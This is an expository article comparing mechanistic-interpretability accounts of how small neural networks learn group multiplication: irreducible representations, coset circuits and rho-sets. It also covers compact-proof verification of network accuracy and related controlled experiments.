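Chughtai and colleagues first tested the account on the logits, without examining the network's internals. They compared all 1.7 million logits of their main S₅ network with the character of each irrep. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the others. Together, the two characters explained 84.8% of the variance. Logits built from these two characters alone had a loss 70% lower than the network's.

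The same two irreps appeared in the weights. The embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, one for the sign irrep and 16 for the entries of the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrices. Seven neurons received only sign information, 119 received only standard information and two were never active.

Ablations then showed which parts of the computation mattered. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 120 answers gives a loss of 4.79.

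| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Remove the standard irrep's ρ(ab) from the neurons' output | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign irrep's ρ(ab) from the neurons' output | 0.0009 |
| Replace the neurons' output with the exact entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the part of the output weights outside both irreps | 4.80 |

Removing the parts of the neurons' output that depend on ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone made no difference. The network evidently relies on something that varies with ab the way the standard irrep does.

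For the sign irrep, the weights also show how the multiplication works. Let s and t be the signs of the two permutations, each 1 or −1. Pairs of ReLU neurons can compute |s + t| and |s − t|, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2st, twice the sign of the product. Stander and colleagues found sign neurons in every network they trained and do not dispute this part of the account.

The network relies mostly on the standard irrep, for which there is no such derivation. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 separate products. Chughtai and colleagues give a formula by which four ReLUs can multiply two numbers chosen from −1, 0 and 1, and they suspect that the network does something similar. But the formula needs a fixed offset in each neuron, and their hidden layer has no bias term to provide one. Their evidence for step 2 is that the neurons' output contains ρ(ab)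 and that the network fails without it. They also recovered the 4 × 4 matrices from the neurons almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method first isolates the part of the output made up of entries of ρ(ab). If this part contains all 16 independent directions, a change of basis will produce the matrices however the neurons computed them.

### Different seeds, different irreps

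Chughtai and colleagues also used group tasks to test the *universality hypothesis*. They distinguish two versions of it. In the strong version, networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. In the weak version, networks share general principles, but each applies them in its own somewhat arbitrary way.

The test covered seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S₅, S₆, and A₅ (the group of even permutations of five objects). For each group, the team trained four networks of the simple design and four one-layer transformers from different random seeds. They also trained 50 networks of the simple design on S₅.

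The results supported the weak version. In every simple network, the learned irreps accounted for more than 98% of both embeddings. Removing those irreps from the neurons' output raised the loss on the training pairs above 5, which is worse than guessing.

But the choice of irreps varied with the seed. All four transformers trained on S₅ used the sign irrep. Two combined it with the standard irrep, and two with the *standard-sign* irrep, whose matrices are the standard ones multiplied by the sign of the permutation. Among the 50 simple networks, the sign and standard irreps were the most common, the standard-sign irrep and the two five-dimensional ones were rarer, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most networks used two irreps, but some used more. The number also depends on the architecture. For addition modulo 113, the simple networks used 10 to 15 frequencies and the transformers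 used three or four.

Some of this randomness was unavoidable. The four transformers trained modulo 113 used 13 different frequencies between them, and only one occurred in more than one network. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant modulo 113 relabels the group, and the right constant turns any frequency into any other. One-hot inputs don't favor any labelling, so the initial weights and the choice of training pairs must determine which frequencies a network learns. The irreps of S₅ are not interchangeable in this way, so the variation there is more interesting.

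Dimension explains only part of the pattern on S₅. The standard and standard-sign irreps both have dimension four, but networks learned the standard-sign irrep less often, even though, according to Chughtai and colleagues, it performs better for the same total weight. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the variation in learned irreps from seed to seed as an open problem.

The order of learning varied too, though less. In the main network, the sign irrep appeared after about 250 passes over the training data and the standard irrep after about 50,000. Lower-dimensional irreps usually came first in other runs. One network grokked in two stages, and its test loss temporarily leveled off while it learned a five-dimensional irrep.

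Chughtai and colleagues conclude that studying one network is not enough to understand how networks in general perform a task. In their main network, they found only two of the six non-trivial irreps that other networks could have used. They hope studying many networks will let researchers compile a "periodic table" of features, which would help someone audit a new network.

The wider survey also shows a weakness in the matrix account. The main network's 84.8% was the best fit to the logits among the 40 networks trained on non-abelian groups, and the other 39 ranged from 25% to 73%. One S₅ network learned the same two irreps as the main one, but their characters explained only 59% of its logits. On the two cyclic groups, the fit was always above 92%. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to ReLUs, which can only approximate a matrix product and leave unwanted terms behind. The terms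 do seem unwanted, since the S₅ networks performed better without them. Still, if 40% of the logits are unexplained, the account is probably missing part of how the network produces them.

### The coset account

Stander and colleagues also began with irreps and the group Fourier transform. They changed their approach after plotting histograms of the neurons' inputs before the ReLU. One neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, and each value corresponded to a coset of a 20-element subgroup called F₂₀. (If the five objects are the numbers modulo 5, F₂₀ consists of the maps x ↦ ax + b with a not zero.) Nearly all the other neurons showed the same pattern for some subgroup.

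To measure this they defined the *coset concentration* of a function f on the cosets of a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = Σ Var(f on one coset) / Var(f), summing over the cosets of H.

It is 0 if f is constant on every coset. A random function scores close to 6 on the six cosets of F₂₀, because the variances are summed, not averaged. The F₂₀ neuron scored 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and less than 0.00001 after 130,000. S₅ and S₆ both have few enough subgroups for a computer to try them all on each neuron; S₆ has 1,455.

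The trained neurons work with pairs of conjugate subgroups. In the example below, the left permutation acts first, the reverse of the order used so far. One neuron's input from the left operand depends only on where the left permutation sends object 1, and its input from the right operand depends only on which object the right permutation sends to place 5.

| Object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
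| Left input, if the left permutation sends 1 to this object | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right input, if the right permutation sends this object to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the left permutation sends 1 to j and the right one sends i to 5. The two inputs add up to 2(i − j), so they cancel exactly when i = j, which is when the product sends 1 to 5 through j. The permutations that send 1 to 5 form a coset of both the subgroup that fixes 1 and the subgroup that fixes 5.

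The ReLU loses part of this information because it also turns negative sums into zero. Of the 25 combinations of i and j, five give a sum of zero, ten a positive sum and ten a negative sum. The product is therefore outside the coset whenever the neuron is active, but it may be inside or outside when the neuron is inactive. A second neuron, with the signs of all its inputs reversed, is active for the other ten combinations. Together the two neurons compute |2(i − j)|, which is zero only on the coset. Whenever either neuron is active, the output weights lower the logits of all candidates that send 1 to 5.

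There are 25 such questions (does the product send 1 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on), and together the answers identify the product. Stander and colleagues report that the network's output weights use the neurons in almost exactly this way. Similar codes exist for every other subgroup of S₅ except the even permutations, which reveal only parity.

The team trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. More than 99.2% of neurons had a coset concentration below 1 for some subgroup, and for most the value was below one in a million. Every network had at least a few neurons of the kind in the example, and when one type of subgroup dominated, it was usually the type in that example. Many networks mixed several types, with some subgroups represented by just one or two neurons. The choice of subgroups therefore varies from seed to seed, much as the choice of irreps does. Some S₆ networks used an exceptional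 family of subgroups, found in no other symmetric group, that have the same structure as S₅ but do not come from fixing an object.

McCracken and colleagues use these results to argue that networks trained on modular addition and networks trained on permutations learn the same algorithm. They base the argument on their approximate cosets for modular addition and on the coset circuits for permutations.

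### Breaking the network on purpose

To check that the coset neurons are responsible for the answers, Stander and colleagues removed all neurons whose concentration was 1 or more. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. This was a weak test because it removed only about one neuron per network on average. A stricter threshold of 0.00001 removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and at least three-quarters of the networks kept 100% accuracy. At one ten-millionth, the median network lost 42 neurons and kept 100% accuracy, but accuracy collapsed in many others.

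They then intervened on the working network in ways meant to test particular features of the circuit. The results are averages over the 128 S₅ networks:

| Intervention | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 22.39 |
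| Reverse the sign of the right input only | 0% | 22.36 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 0 and spread 0.1 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Add noise with mean 0 and spread 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add noise with mean 1 and spread 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise with mean −1 and spread 1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

These results all fit the coset account. Reversing one input stops the pairs from cancelling, while reversing both only swaps the roles of each neuron and its mirror image. Noise with a positive mean does more harm than noise with a negative mean, as expected if neurons must stay inactive when their inputs cancel.

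The matrix account also predicts much of this evidence. Changing ρ(a) to −ρ(a) changes the product to −ρ(ab), which gives the correct answer the lowest score instead of the highest. Changing the sign of both matrices leaves the product unchanged. The sign reversals therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts. Swapping the embeddings disconnects each one from the weights trained to work with it, which would damage almost any network.

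Stander and colleagues put the most weight on the result of replacing the activation function with the absolute value, which cut the loss by a factor of about five million. They call this a "very strange property" that the matrix account does not predict. It has a simple explanation in their own circuit, where a neuron and its mirror image together compute |x|. After the replacement, each computes |x| alone, so their combined output doubles. Doubling all the logits roughly squares a loss this small, which alone would bring it down to about 4 × 10⁻¹².

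The replacement would also help a network that multiplies. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. Only the |x|/2 term is nonlinear, so any multiplication has to come from that term, and the replacement doubles it. Wu and colleagues also attribute the fall in loss to this doubling. When they repeated the interventions on addition modulo 53, where no useful subgroups exist, the results changed in the same directions.

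### Why the same measurements fit both accounts

Stander and colleagues accept that the weights concentrate on a few irreps. They argue that cosets produce this pattern as a by-product, because a function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup has a sparse Fourier transform, as in the earlier example on S₃.

To see why this holds in general, take a subgroup H and an irrep ρ, and let P be the average of the matrices ρ(h) over all h in H. Multiplying P by ρ(k), for any k in H, only reorders the terms of the average, so P maps every vector to one that H leaves fixed. If H fixes no nonzero vector in the irrep, P is the zero matrix. Up to a constant factor, P is also the Fourier coefficient at ρ of the function that equals 1 on H and 0 elsewhere. Replacing H with one of its other cosets in this function multiplies the coefficient by another matrix, so a zero coefficient stays zero. A function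 that is constant on the cosets of H is a weighted sum of these functions, so it can have nonzero coefficients only at irreps in which H fixes some nonzero vector.

The subgroup of S₅ that fixes one object has five cosets, so the functions that are constant on each coset form a five-dimensional space. This space contains only the trivial irrep and the four-dimensional standard irrep. In the example neuron, the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 sum to zero, so the trivial part is zero. The neuron's left input therefore lies entirely in the standard irrep, even though its definition uses no representation matrices.

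The logits also fit both descriptions. Stander and colleagues found that they correlate with characters because the network is in effect counting the cosets that ab and c share. For the subgroups that fix one object, each shared coset corresponds to an object that ab and c send to the same place. The standard character is that count minus 1, so counting shared cosets and taking the trace of a matrix product rank the candidates in the same order.

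The ablations do not help decide between the two accounts either. One entry of the product's permutation matrix shows whether the product sends 1 to 5, and apart from a constant, that entry comes from the standard irrep. Removing the standard irrep's ρ(ab) from a coset network would therefore delete exactly the information its neurons had computed about the product.

It is even possible to calculate what the example neuron would have looked like to Chughtai and colleagues. They split the variance of the 119 standard neurons into parts that depend on a, on b and on the product. The example neuron outputs 2(i − j) if i is greater than j, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all pairs with a given product, its output is 0 if the product sends 1 to 5 and 2 if it does not. Here is the full breakdown:

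| Part of the neurons' variance | Measured by Chughtai and colleagues | Calculated for the example neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on a alone | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Depends on b alone | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Depends on ab alone | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Remainder | 12.1% | 10.6% |

The match depends partly on the evenly spaced values in the example, and other spacings would give different percentages. But coset neurons would produce measurements close to those offered as evidence of matrix multiplication.

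### Where the accounts really differ

Stander and colleagues looked for representation matrices but, apart from the sign irrep, found no evidence that the embeddings or output weights act as a lookup table for their entries, or that the hidden layer multiplies matrices. They did not repeat every ablation from the earlier study.

Their best positive evidence is that the neurons' inputs are nearly constant on cosets. The linear combinations of the standard irrep's entries form a 16-dimensional space, and most of them are not constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. If the network only needed to store ρ(a) in some form, nothing would favor the rare combinations that are. Chughtai and colleagues had already seen signs of this pattern. In their two-dimensional plots, the embeddings clustered into cosets of a 12-element subgroup, but the subgroup changed from run to run, and they doubted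 whether such plots meant anything.

Stander and colleagues also take the neurons' output weights as evidence that the network's computation is organised by coset, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Neurons that detect the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, while neurons whose subgroups are merely conjugate have a correlation of almost zero, even though they often use the same irrep. However, different entries of an irrep's matrices are orthogonal as functions on the group, so neurons that wrote to different entries of ρ(ab) would be uncorrelated too.

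The coset account also leaves the neurons' use of irreps unexplained. Of the 17 types of subgroup in S₅, excluding the trivial one and the whole group, only three have a single irrep besides the trivial one, including the subgroup that fixes one object. The others spread over two or more. For example, a coset of the 12-element subgroup that keeps two objects apart from the other three splits 56% to 44% between the standard irrep and a five-dimensional one. Yet the trained neurons concentrate on one irrep even when they use such subgroups, because their values on the cosets make the other irreps cancel. For one ten-element subgroup, the neurons used either of two five-dimensional irreps, depending on the run. Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain this, yet they doubt that the irrep has any connection with what the circuit is doing. That doubt is hard to reconcile with such consistent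 cancellation.

The middle step remains in dispute. To find out by matrix multiplication whether the product sends 1 to 5, a network would add five products, one for each object that 1 might pass through on the way. The pair of neurons in the example instead adds two numbers and checks whether they cancel, which is a different computation even though it yields information about the same matrix entry. The evidence here favours Stander and colleagues, but irreps still describe the embeddings and the logits better than cosets alone do. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), a study of how networks keep track of a changing state, credits Wu and colleagues with connecting the two accounts. They did so through ρ-sets, which are sets of vectors that an irrep permutes.

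## Proof: explanations converted into guarantees of accuracy

Wu and colleagues proposed a third account of the S₅ networks and wanted a way to score it against the other two. They used the method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which converts an explanation of a network into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. An explanation scores better when the guaranteed accuracy is higher and when the proof takes less computation compared with trying every input.

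### How an explanation becomes a proof

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The program's running time is the measure of the proof's length, and it doesn't include the time a researcher spends finding the explanation.

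Some proofs of a network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. A program can immediately return 0 as a lower bound, or it can run the network on every input and return the exact accuracy. If it tests only half the inputs, the highest accuracy it can guarantee is 50%. An explanation has to provide a better guarantee for the same amount of computation. Gross told Filan (2025), in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the project began as a search for guarantees and became a way of measuring explanations because guarantees are so hard to get. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical framework for interpretability research, notes that the method assesses an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

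A proof is stricter than an ablation. Researchers usually ablate the parts of a network they can't explain by setting them to zero or to an average. In a proof, they have to assume that those parts take the most harmful values possible, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*.

They tried the method on 151 one-layer transformers, without a ReLU layer, that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay exponentially more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. There are about 16.8 million inputs. One proof avoids most of them by showing that a sequence must come out right if certain simpler sequences made from its numbers do, so that it only has to loop over triples of numbers. Cheaper proofs loop over pairs and rely on more of the explanation:

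| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Loop over triples | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Loop over pairs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Loop over pairs, with cheaper approximations of two components | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The guarantees weaken because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small remainder left in each weight matrix after they subtract the explained part. This noise does no harm in practice. But the network multiplies several matrices together, and a proof that takes little compute has to allow for the worst way their remainders could combine. That worst case can be orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

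### A ReLU layer as numerical integration

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the standard to the pizza algorithm for modular addition, which needs the ReLU layer to double an angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every input, but by the new standard this check explains nothing about the layer.

Yip and colleagues studied transformers with constant attention that add modulo 59. Nearly every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ. Apart from the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), which is the same for all neurons of that frequency, its input is cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ). Its output weight for a candidate c is close to cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the phase. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles under a curve. With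 infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over one full turn:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

Substituting θ = φ + w(a + b)/2 shows why. The integrand repeats after a full turn, so shifting the starting point doesn't change the integral. The ReLU now contains only cos θ, so it no longer depends on a or b, and the other factor becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)). Expanding that factor gives a sine term that integrates to zero and a cosine term that integrates to cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of ReLU[cos θ] cos 2θ, which is ⅔.

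A real network has 512 neurons, so the proof must bound how far the rectangles stray from the curve. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to handle, and an absolute value. For the absolute value, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2 in either direction, which limits the error of each rectangle for all a, b and c at once, and the program needs only one pass over the neurons. In the main network, the upper bounds on relative error for the four frequencies range from 0.48 to 0.70, while the actual errors are 0.03 to 0.05. Any bound below 1 counts as informative, though a naive bound already gives 0.85.

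The result bounds the error of one layer but doesn't guarantee that the network adds correctly. It also doesn't apply to every network. Of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. For 82% of the frequencies these networks used, the actual errors were below 0.1.

The analysis also explains why the network's logits fit the clock formula better (98% of the variance) than the pizza formula (86%), although the network has no learned attention. The absolute-value part of the ReLU follows the pizza formula, with a fit of 99%, but most neurons also have a weaker wave at twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)). When a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, the pizza score fades, but −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so the added term raises the correct answer's logit.

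### The ρ-set circuit

According to Gross, the shift of variables in the integral inspired the work on groups. Wu and colleagues found a similar structure in the S₅ networks, with finite sums in place of integrals.

A *ρ-set* is a finite set B of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute. The three corners of the triangle form a ρ-set for the triangle irrep of S₃, and five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions form one for the standard irrep of S₅. Wu and colleagues recovered ρ-sets from the weights of networks trained on S₄ and A₅. The vectors form the corners of a tetrahedron for S₄ and an icosahedron for A₅.

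A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors b and b′ in B, and all the neurons share one further vector a. Up to scale, the neuron for b and b′ has these weights:

- input from the left operand: bᵀρ(x)a
- input from the right operand: −aᵀρ(y)b′
- output to candidate z: −bᵀρ(z)b′

The circuit's contribution to the logit of z is therefore

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′], summing over all b and b′ in B.

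Now write s for ρ(x⁻¹)b and t for ρ(y)b′. The matrices preserve length, so bᵀρ(x)a equals sᵀa. Similarly, aᵀρ(y)b′ equals aᵀt, and bᵀρ(z)b′ equals sᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)t. Since ρ only permutes B, the vectors s and t run through B exactly as b and b′ do, and the sum becomes

f(z | x, y) = −Σ sᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)t · ReLU[aᵀ(s − t)], summing over all s and t in B.

The operands have disappeared from the ReLU. The score now depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy.

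For the standard irrep of S₅, this circuit contains the coset neuron from the previous section. We number the five vectors of B from 1 to 5 and write a for the list (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) from that example. Products are read in the usual order, so y acts first in xy. The neuron for the pair (i, j) takes the entry of a for the object that x sends to i and subtracts the entry for the object that y sends j to. These entries cancel if the two objects are the same, in which case xy sends j to i. The circuit therefore has 25 such neurons, one for each question of whether xy sends a given j to a given i, and they all use the same five values.

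The scores are also easy to work out. With g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the formula reduces to

f = 8 − Σ ReLU[a at g(j) − a at j], summing over the five objects j.

The correct answer leaves every object in place and scores 8. Any other permutation moves some object to a position with a higher value, which lowers the score by at least 2, so no wrong answer scores above 6. The margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of operands. No neuron needs the mirror image that Stander and colleagues described, because the linear halves of the ReLUs cancel across the whole circuit.

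Wu and colleagues call such a function *bi-equivariant*, meaning equivariant in each input separately. If x changes to gx, the score that belonged to z moves to gz, and if y changes to yg, it moves to zg. Other researchers build symmetry into a network's architecture. This architecture does not impose it, but the trained networks still come close to bi-equivariance.

### Why one irrep is commoner than another

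The size of the smallest ρ-set explains why networks learn the standard irrep of S₅ more often than the standard-sign irrep, although both have dimension four. The standard irrep's smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. In the standard-sign irrep, odd permutations also reverse each vector, so the set must include the five opposite vectors too. A complete circuit then needs 10² = 100 of the 128 available neurons.

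The other irreps fit the pattern. The smallest ρ-set has 2 vectors for the sign irrep, 6 and 10 for the two five-dimensional irreps, and 20 for the six-dimensional one. Wu and colleagues list 12 instead of 10, but 12 is the size of the subgroup that fixes one of the vectors, so the set has 120/12 = 10 vectors. They report that networks learn irreps with smaller sets more often, though the standard-sign irrep and one of the five-dimensional irreps both need 10 vectors, so set size cannot distinguish them. A complete circuit for the six-dimensional irrep would need 400 neurons, and Chughtai and colleagues' 50 simple S₅ networks never learned it. The explanation came after the data, and evidence that wider networks learn the larger sets more often would make it more convincing.

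### How the three descriptions of a neuron fit together

Chughtai and colleagues found that each neuron's weights are *irrep-sparse*, meaning that as a function on the group they have the form f(g) = tr(ρ(g)A) for one irrep ρ and some matrix A. Stander and colleagues found that the weights are *coset-concentrated*, meaning nearly constant on the cosets of a subgroup H. Wu and colleagues add the *projected ρ-set*, a function f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b where b belongs to a ρ-set and some non-identity group element fixes b.

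Every projected ρ-set has both of the earlier properties. It is irrep-sparse because aᵀρ(g)b is a combination of the entries of ρ(g). If h leaves b fixed, then ρ(gh)b = ρ(g)ρ(h)b = ρ(g)b, so f has the same value at gh as at g. It is therefore constant on the left cosets of the subgroup that fixes b. (Weights of the form bᵀρ(g)a are constant on right cosets in the same way.)

For the converse, suppose that f has both properties. Averaging f over each coset of H does not change it, so we can replace A with PA, where P is the average of the matrices ρ(h) over H. As the previous section showed, P maps every vector to one that H fixes. If H fixes only the multiples of a single vector b, then PA has the form baᵀ for some a, which gives f(g) = tr(ρ(g)baᵀ) = aᵀρ(g)b. There are finitely many vectors ρ(g)b, and ρ permutes them, so f is a projected ρ-set.

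Wu and colleagues state the converse for all subgroups, but it does not hold for all of them. Let χ be the standard character of S₅ and take f(g) = χ(g) + χ(g(12)). This function is constant on the cosets of {e, (12)} and uses only the standard irrep, but its matrix A is the identity plus ρ((12)), which has rank 3. The matrix of a projected ρ-set always has rank 1. The exception matters little here, because each subgroup corresponding to one of the smallest ρ-sets of S₅ fixes only one direction in its irrep. Wu and colleagues also measured the matrices in their trained networks and found them close to rank 1.

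Neither irrep sparsity nor coset concentration is enough alone. The standard character is irrep-sparse, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it cannot be constant on cosets. A function that equals 1 on one coset and 0 elsewhere is coset-concentrated, but it always contains the trivial irrep and at least one other, so it is not irrep-sparse.

### The verifier and its results

Wu and colleagues turned the ρ-set account into a program with four steps:

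1. Build an idealised network that follows the ρ-set formula exactly, using labels that say which irrep and which vectors each neuron uses.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the correct answer to every other.
3. For each pair of operands, find an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of them right.

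Wrong labels cannot produce a false guarantee. They make the idealised network a poor match for the real one, and the guarantee falls.

Let m be the number of neurons and |G| the number of group elements. One run of the network takes about m|G| operations, so trying all |G|² pairs takes about m|G|³. Because the idealised network is bi-equivariant, its margin is the same for every pair, so step 2 needs only one run. Step 3 saves a factor of |G| by bounding all 120 logit errors at once instead of computing the individual logits. The bound is the overall size of the error in the neurons' outputs multiplied by the size of the largest set of output weights. The total is about m|G|² operations, which on S₅ is 1.8 million instead of 221 million, ignoring constant factors. The verifier took 0.75 seconds and brute force took 2.20 seconds, so the proof is about three times faster.

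Of the 100 networks trained on S₅, 45 received a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but most were close to either 100% or 0%. Brute force showed that nearly all the networks were fully accurate. The low guarantees therefore came from the explanation or the proof, and Wu and colleagues looked inside the networks to find out which.

Wu and colleagues found that the ρ-set account does not hold for 45 of the networks. In some, the vector a varies from neuron to neuron, which breaks the change of variables. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, as if training had settled on a worse solution. In others, some pairs of vectors have no neuron, and they suspect that the network approximates the full sum much as the modular-addition networks approximate an integral. The remaining 55 networks had an average accuracy guarantee of 91.7%, and replacing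 all their weights with idealised ones lowered the loss.

The account failed more often on other groups, for 48% of the networks trained on S₄ and 78% of those trained on A₅, mostly because of missing pairs. Attempts to prove that the loss is low, which also depends on the network's confidence, produced no useful guarantees even on S₅.

In the abstract of the first version, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues wrote that their new explanation "unifies" the earlier ones. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they called it a step towards unifying them. The weaker wording is right, because although every network they examined had irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated neurons, they could explain how the neurons work together in only about half.

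### What a failed guarantee means

Wu and colleagues also wrote a verifier for the coset account, and it never produced a guarantee above 0%. This does not refute Stander and colleagues, whose account identifies which inputs cancel but not how strongly a neuron responds when they don't. The verifier therefore has to assume the weakest response that the weights allow. The margins it found were above zero but smaller than the possible error. The account also leaves out the bias term, but removing the bias from the networks did not raise the guarantee above 0%. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic, since turning an informal explanation into a proof is itself an informal step.

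Other results confirm that a weak guarantee can come from a weak proof. Yip and colleagues' error limits are more than ten times the actual errors, even though the integral describes the layer well. For the largest-of-four networks, the guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9% without an algebraic refinement for bounding sums, although the networks and the explanation are unchanged. The guarantee therefore depends on the skill of the person writing the proof as well as the quality of the explanation. A high guarantee is still good evidence for an explanation. When the guarantee is low, there is reason to look inside the network, as Wu and colleagues did.

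Interventions have the opposite weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated those of Stander and colleagues on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53, a group with no subgroups that could support a coset circuit:

| Intervention | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 17.2 |
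| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 and spread 1 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 and spread 1 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The base loss is higher than on S₅ because these networks trained for less time, but the pattern is the same. Swapping the embeddings is ruinous even though addition is commutative, so that result was never a sign of non-commutative structure. Stander and colleagues' interventions could have exposed a false account, but passing them says little in favour of cosets. (The approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues do exist modulo 53, so the rerun counts only against reading the interventions as evidence for exact ones.)

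### Attempts on larger networks

The proof for S₅ takes little computation because exact symmetry lets one margin cover every input. Language has no such symmetry, but Gross told Filan that he expects a looser version to carry over, in which a network treats some inputs alike, such as synonyms, and ignores other differences. He considers noise the biggest obstacle and was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress it, but he had seen nothing that looked like a fundamental barrier. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the original work, is more pessimistic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" and treats compact proofs as a starting point for alternatives.

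So far the evidence favours ARC. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing each proof by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations in many layers as combinations of features from one learned dictionary. The proof treats this description as the idealised network and bounds, layer by layer, how much the real activations can differ from it. To avoid checking every input, it handles features one at a time, so any interaction between them adds to the error. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bounds were informative within single ReLU layers but vacuous for the whole model.

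The failure did show where the explanation is inadequate. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total feature input to a typical neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised this to 60% while barely reducing reconstruction accuracy. But the penalty changes only the description of the model, and a proof for the whole model is still not feasible.

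*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) addresses the narrower question of how far interpretable stand-ins for parts of a language model can deviate from the originals when someone rewords a sentence. It uses formal verification to prove an upper limit on the deviation, and it searches for rewordings that make the deviation as large as possible. If the limit is high but the search finds only small deviations, the proof may be at fault, whereas a large deviation found by the search is a real failure of the stand-in. In GPT-2, both the limit and the largest deviation found rise in the later layers, so the stand-ins there are less faithful. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut its proven limit by about 90%, but even then only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after rewording. The verifier also handles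 each layer separately and cannot yet follow errors through the whole model, where they could build up as they did in the largest-of-four networks, making the proofs that took the least computation fail.

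## Controlled comparison: matched groups and probes with controls

Proofs and ablations examine one trained network at a time, but researchers can also test an explanation by comparing two cases that differ only in the property the explanation depends on. Multiplication tables often allow an exact comparison of this kind. It is harder with natural data, because two sets of sentences that differ in grammar usually differ in vocabulary and length as well.

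Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, used this to separate a table's group structure from its surface regularities. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column. Every group's multiplication table is a Latin square, but most Latin squares do not come from groups. The team took addition modulo 97 and shuffled its rows, columns and symbols. The result looks like noise. Written as a polynomial, one shuffled table has 9,118 terms, about as many as a Latin square assembled at random. Yet all 30 networks trained on shuffled addition generalised, with a median accuracy of 100%. The 24 networks trained on random squares memorised their examples and scored below 0.14% on the rest, worse than the 1% from guessing. (Repeating a symbol already seen in the same row or column is always wrong,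 so a network can do worse than chance.)

Gu and colleagues prove that as random Latin squares grow, no method, including these networks, can reliably fill in even a fixed share of the missing entries from a fixed fraction of the table. The comparison therefore shows that the networks exploit group structure, but not how they do so.

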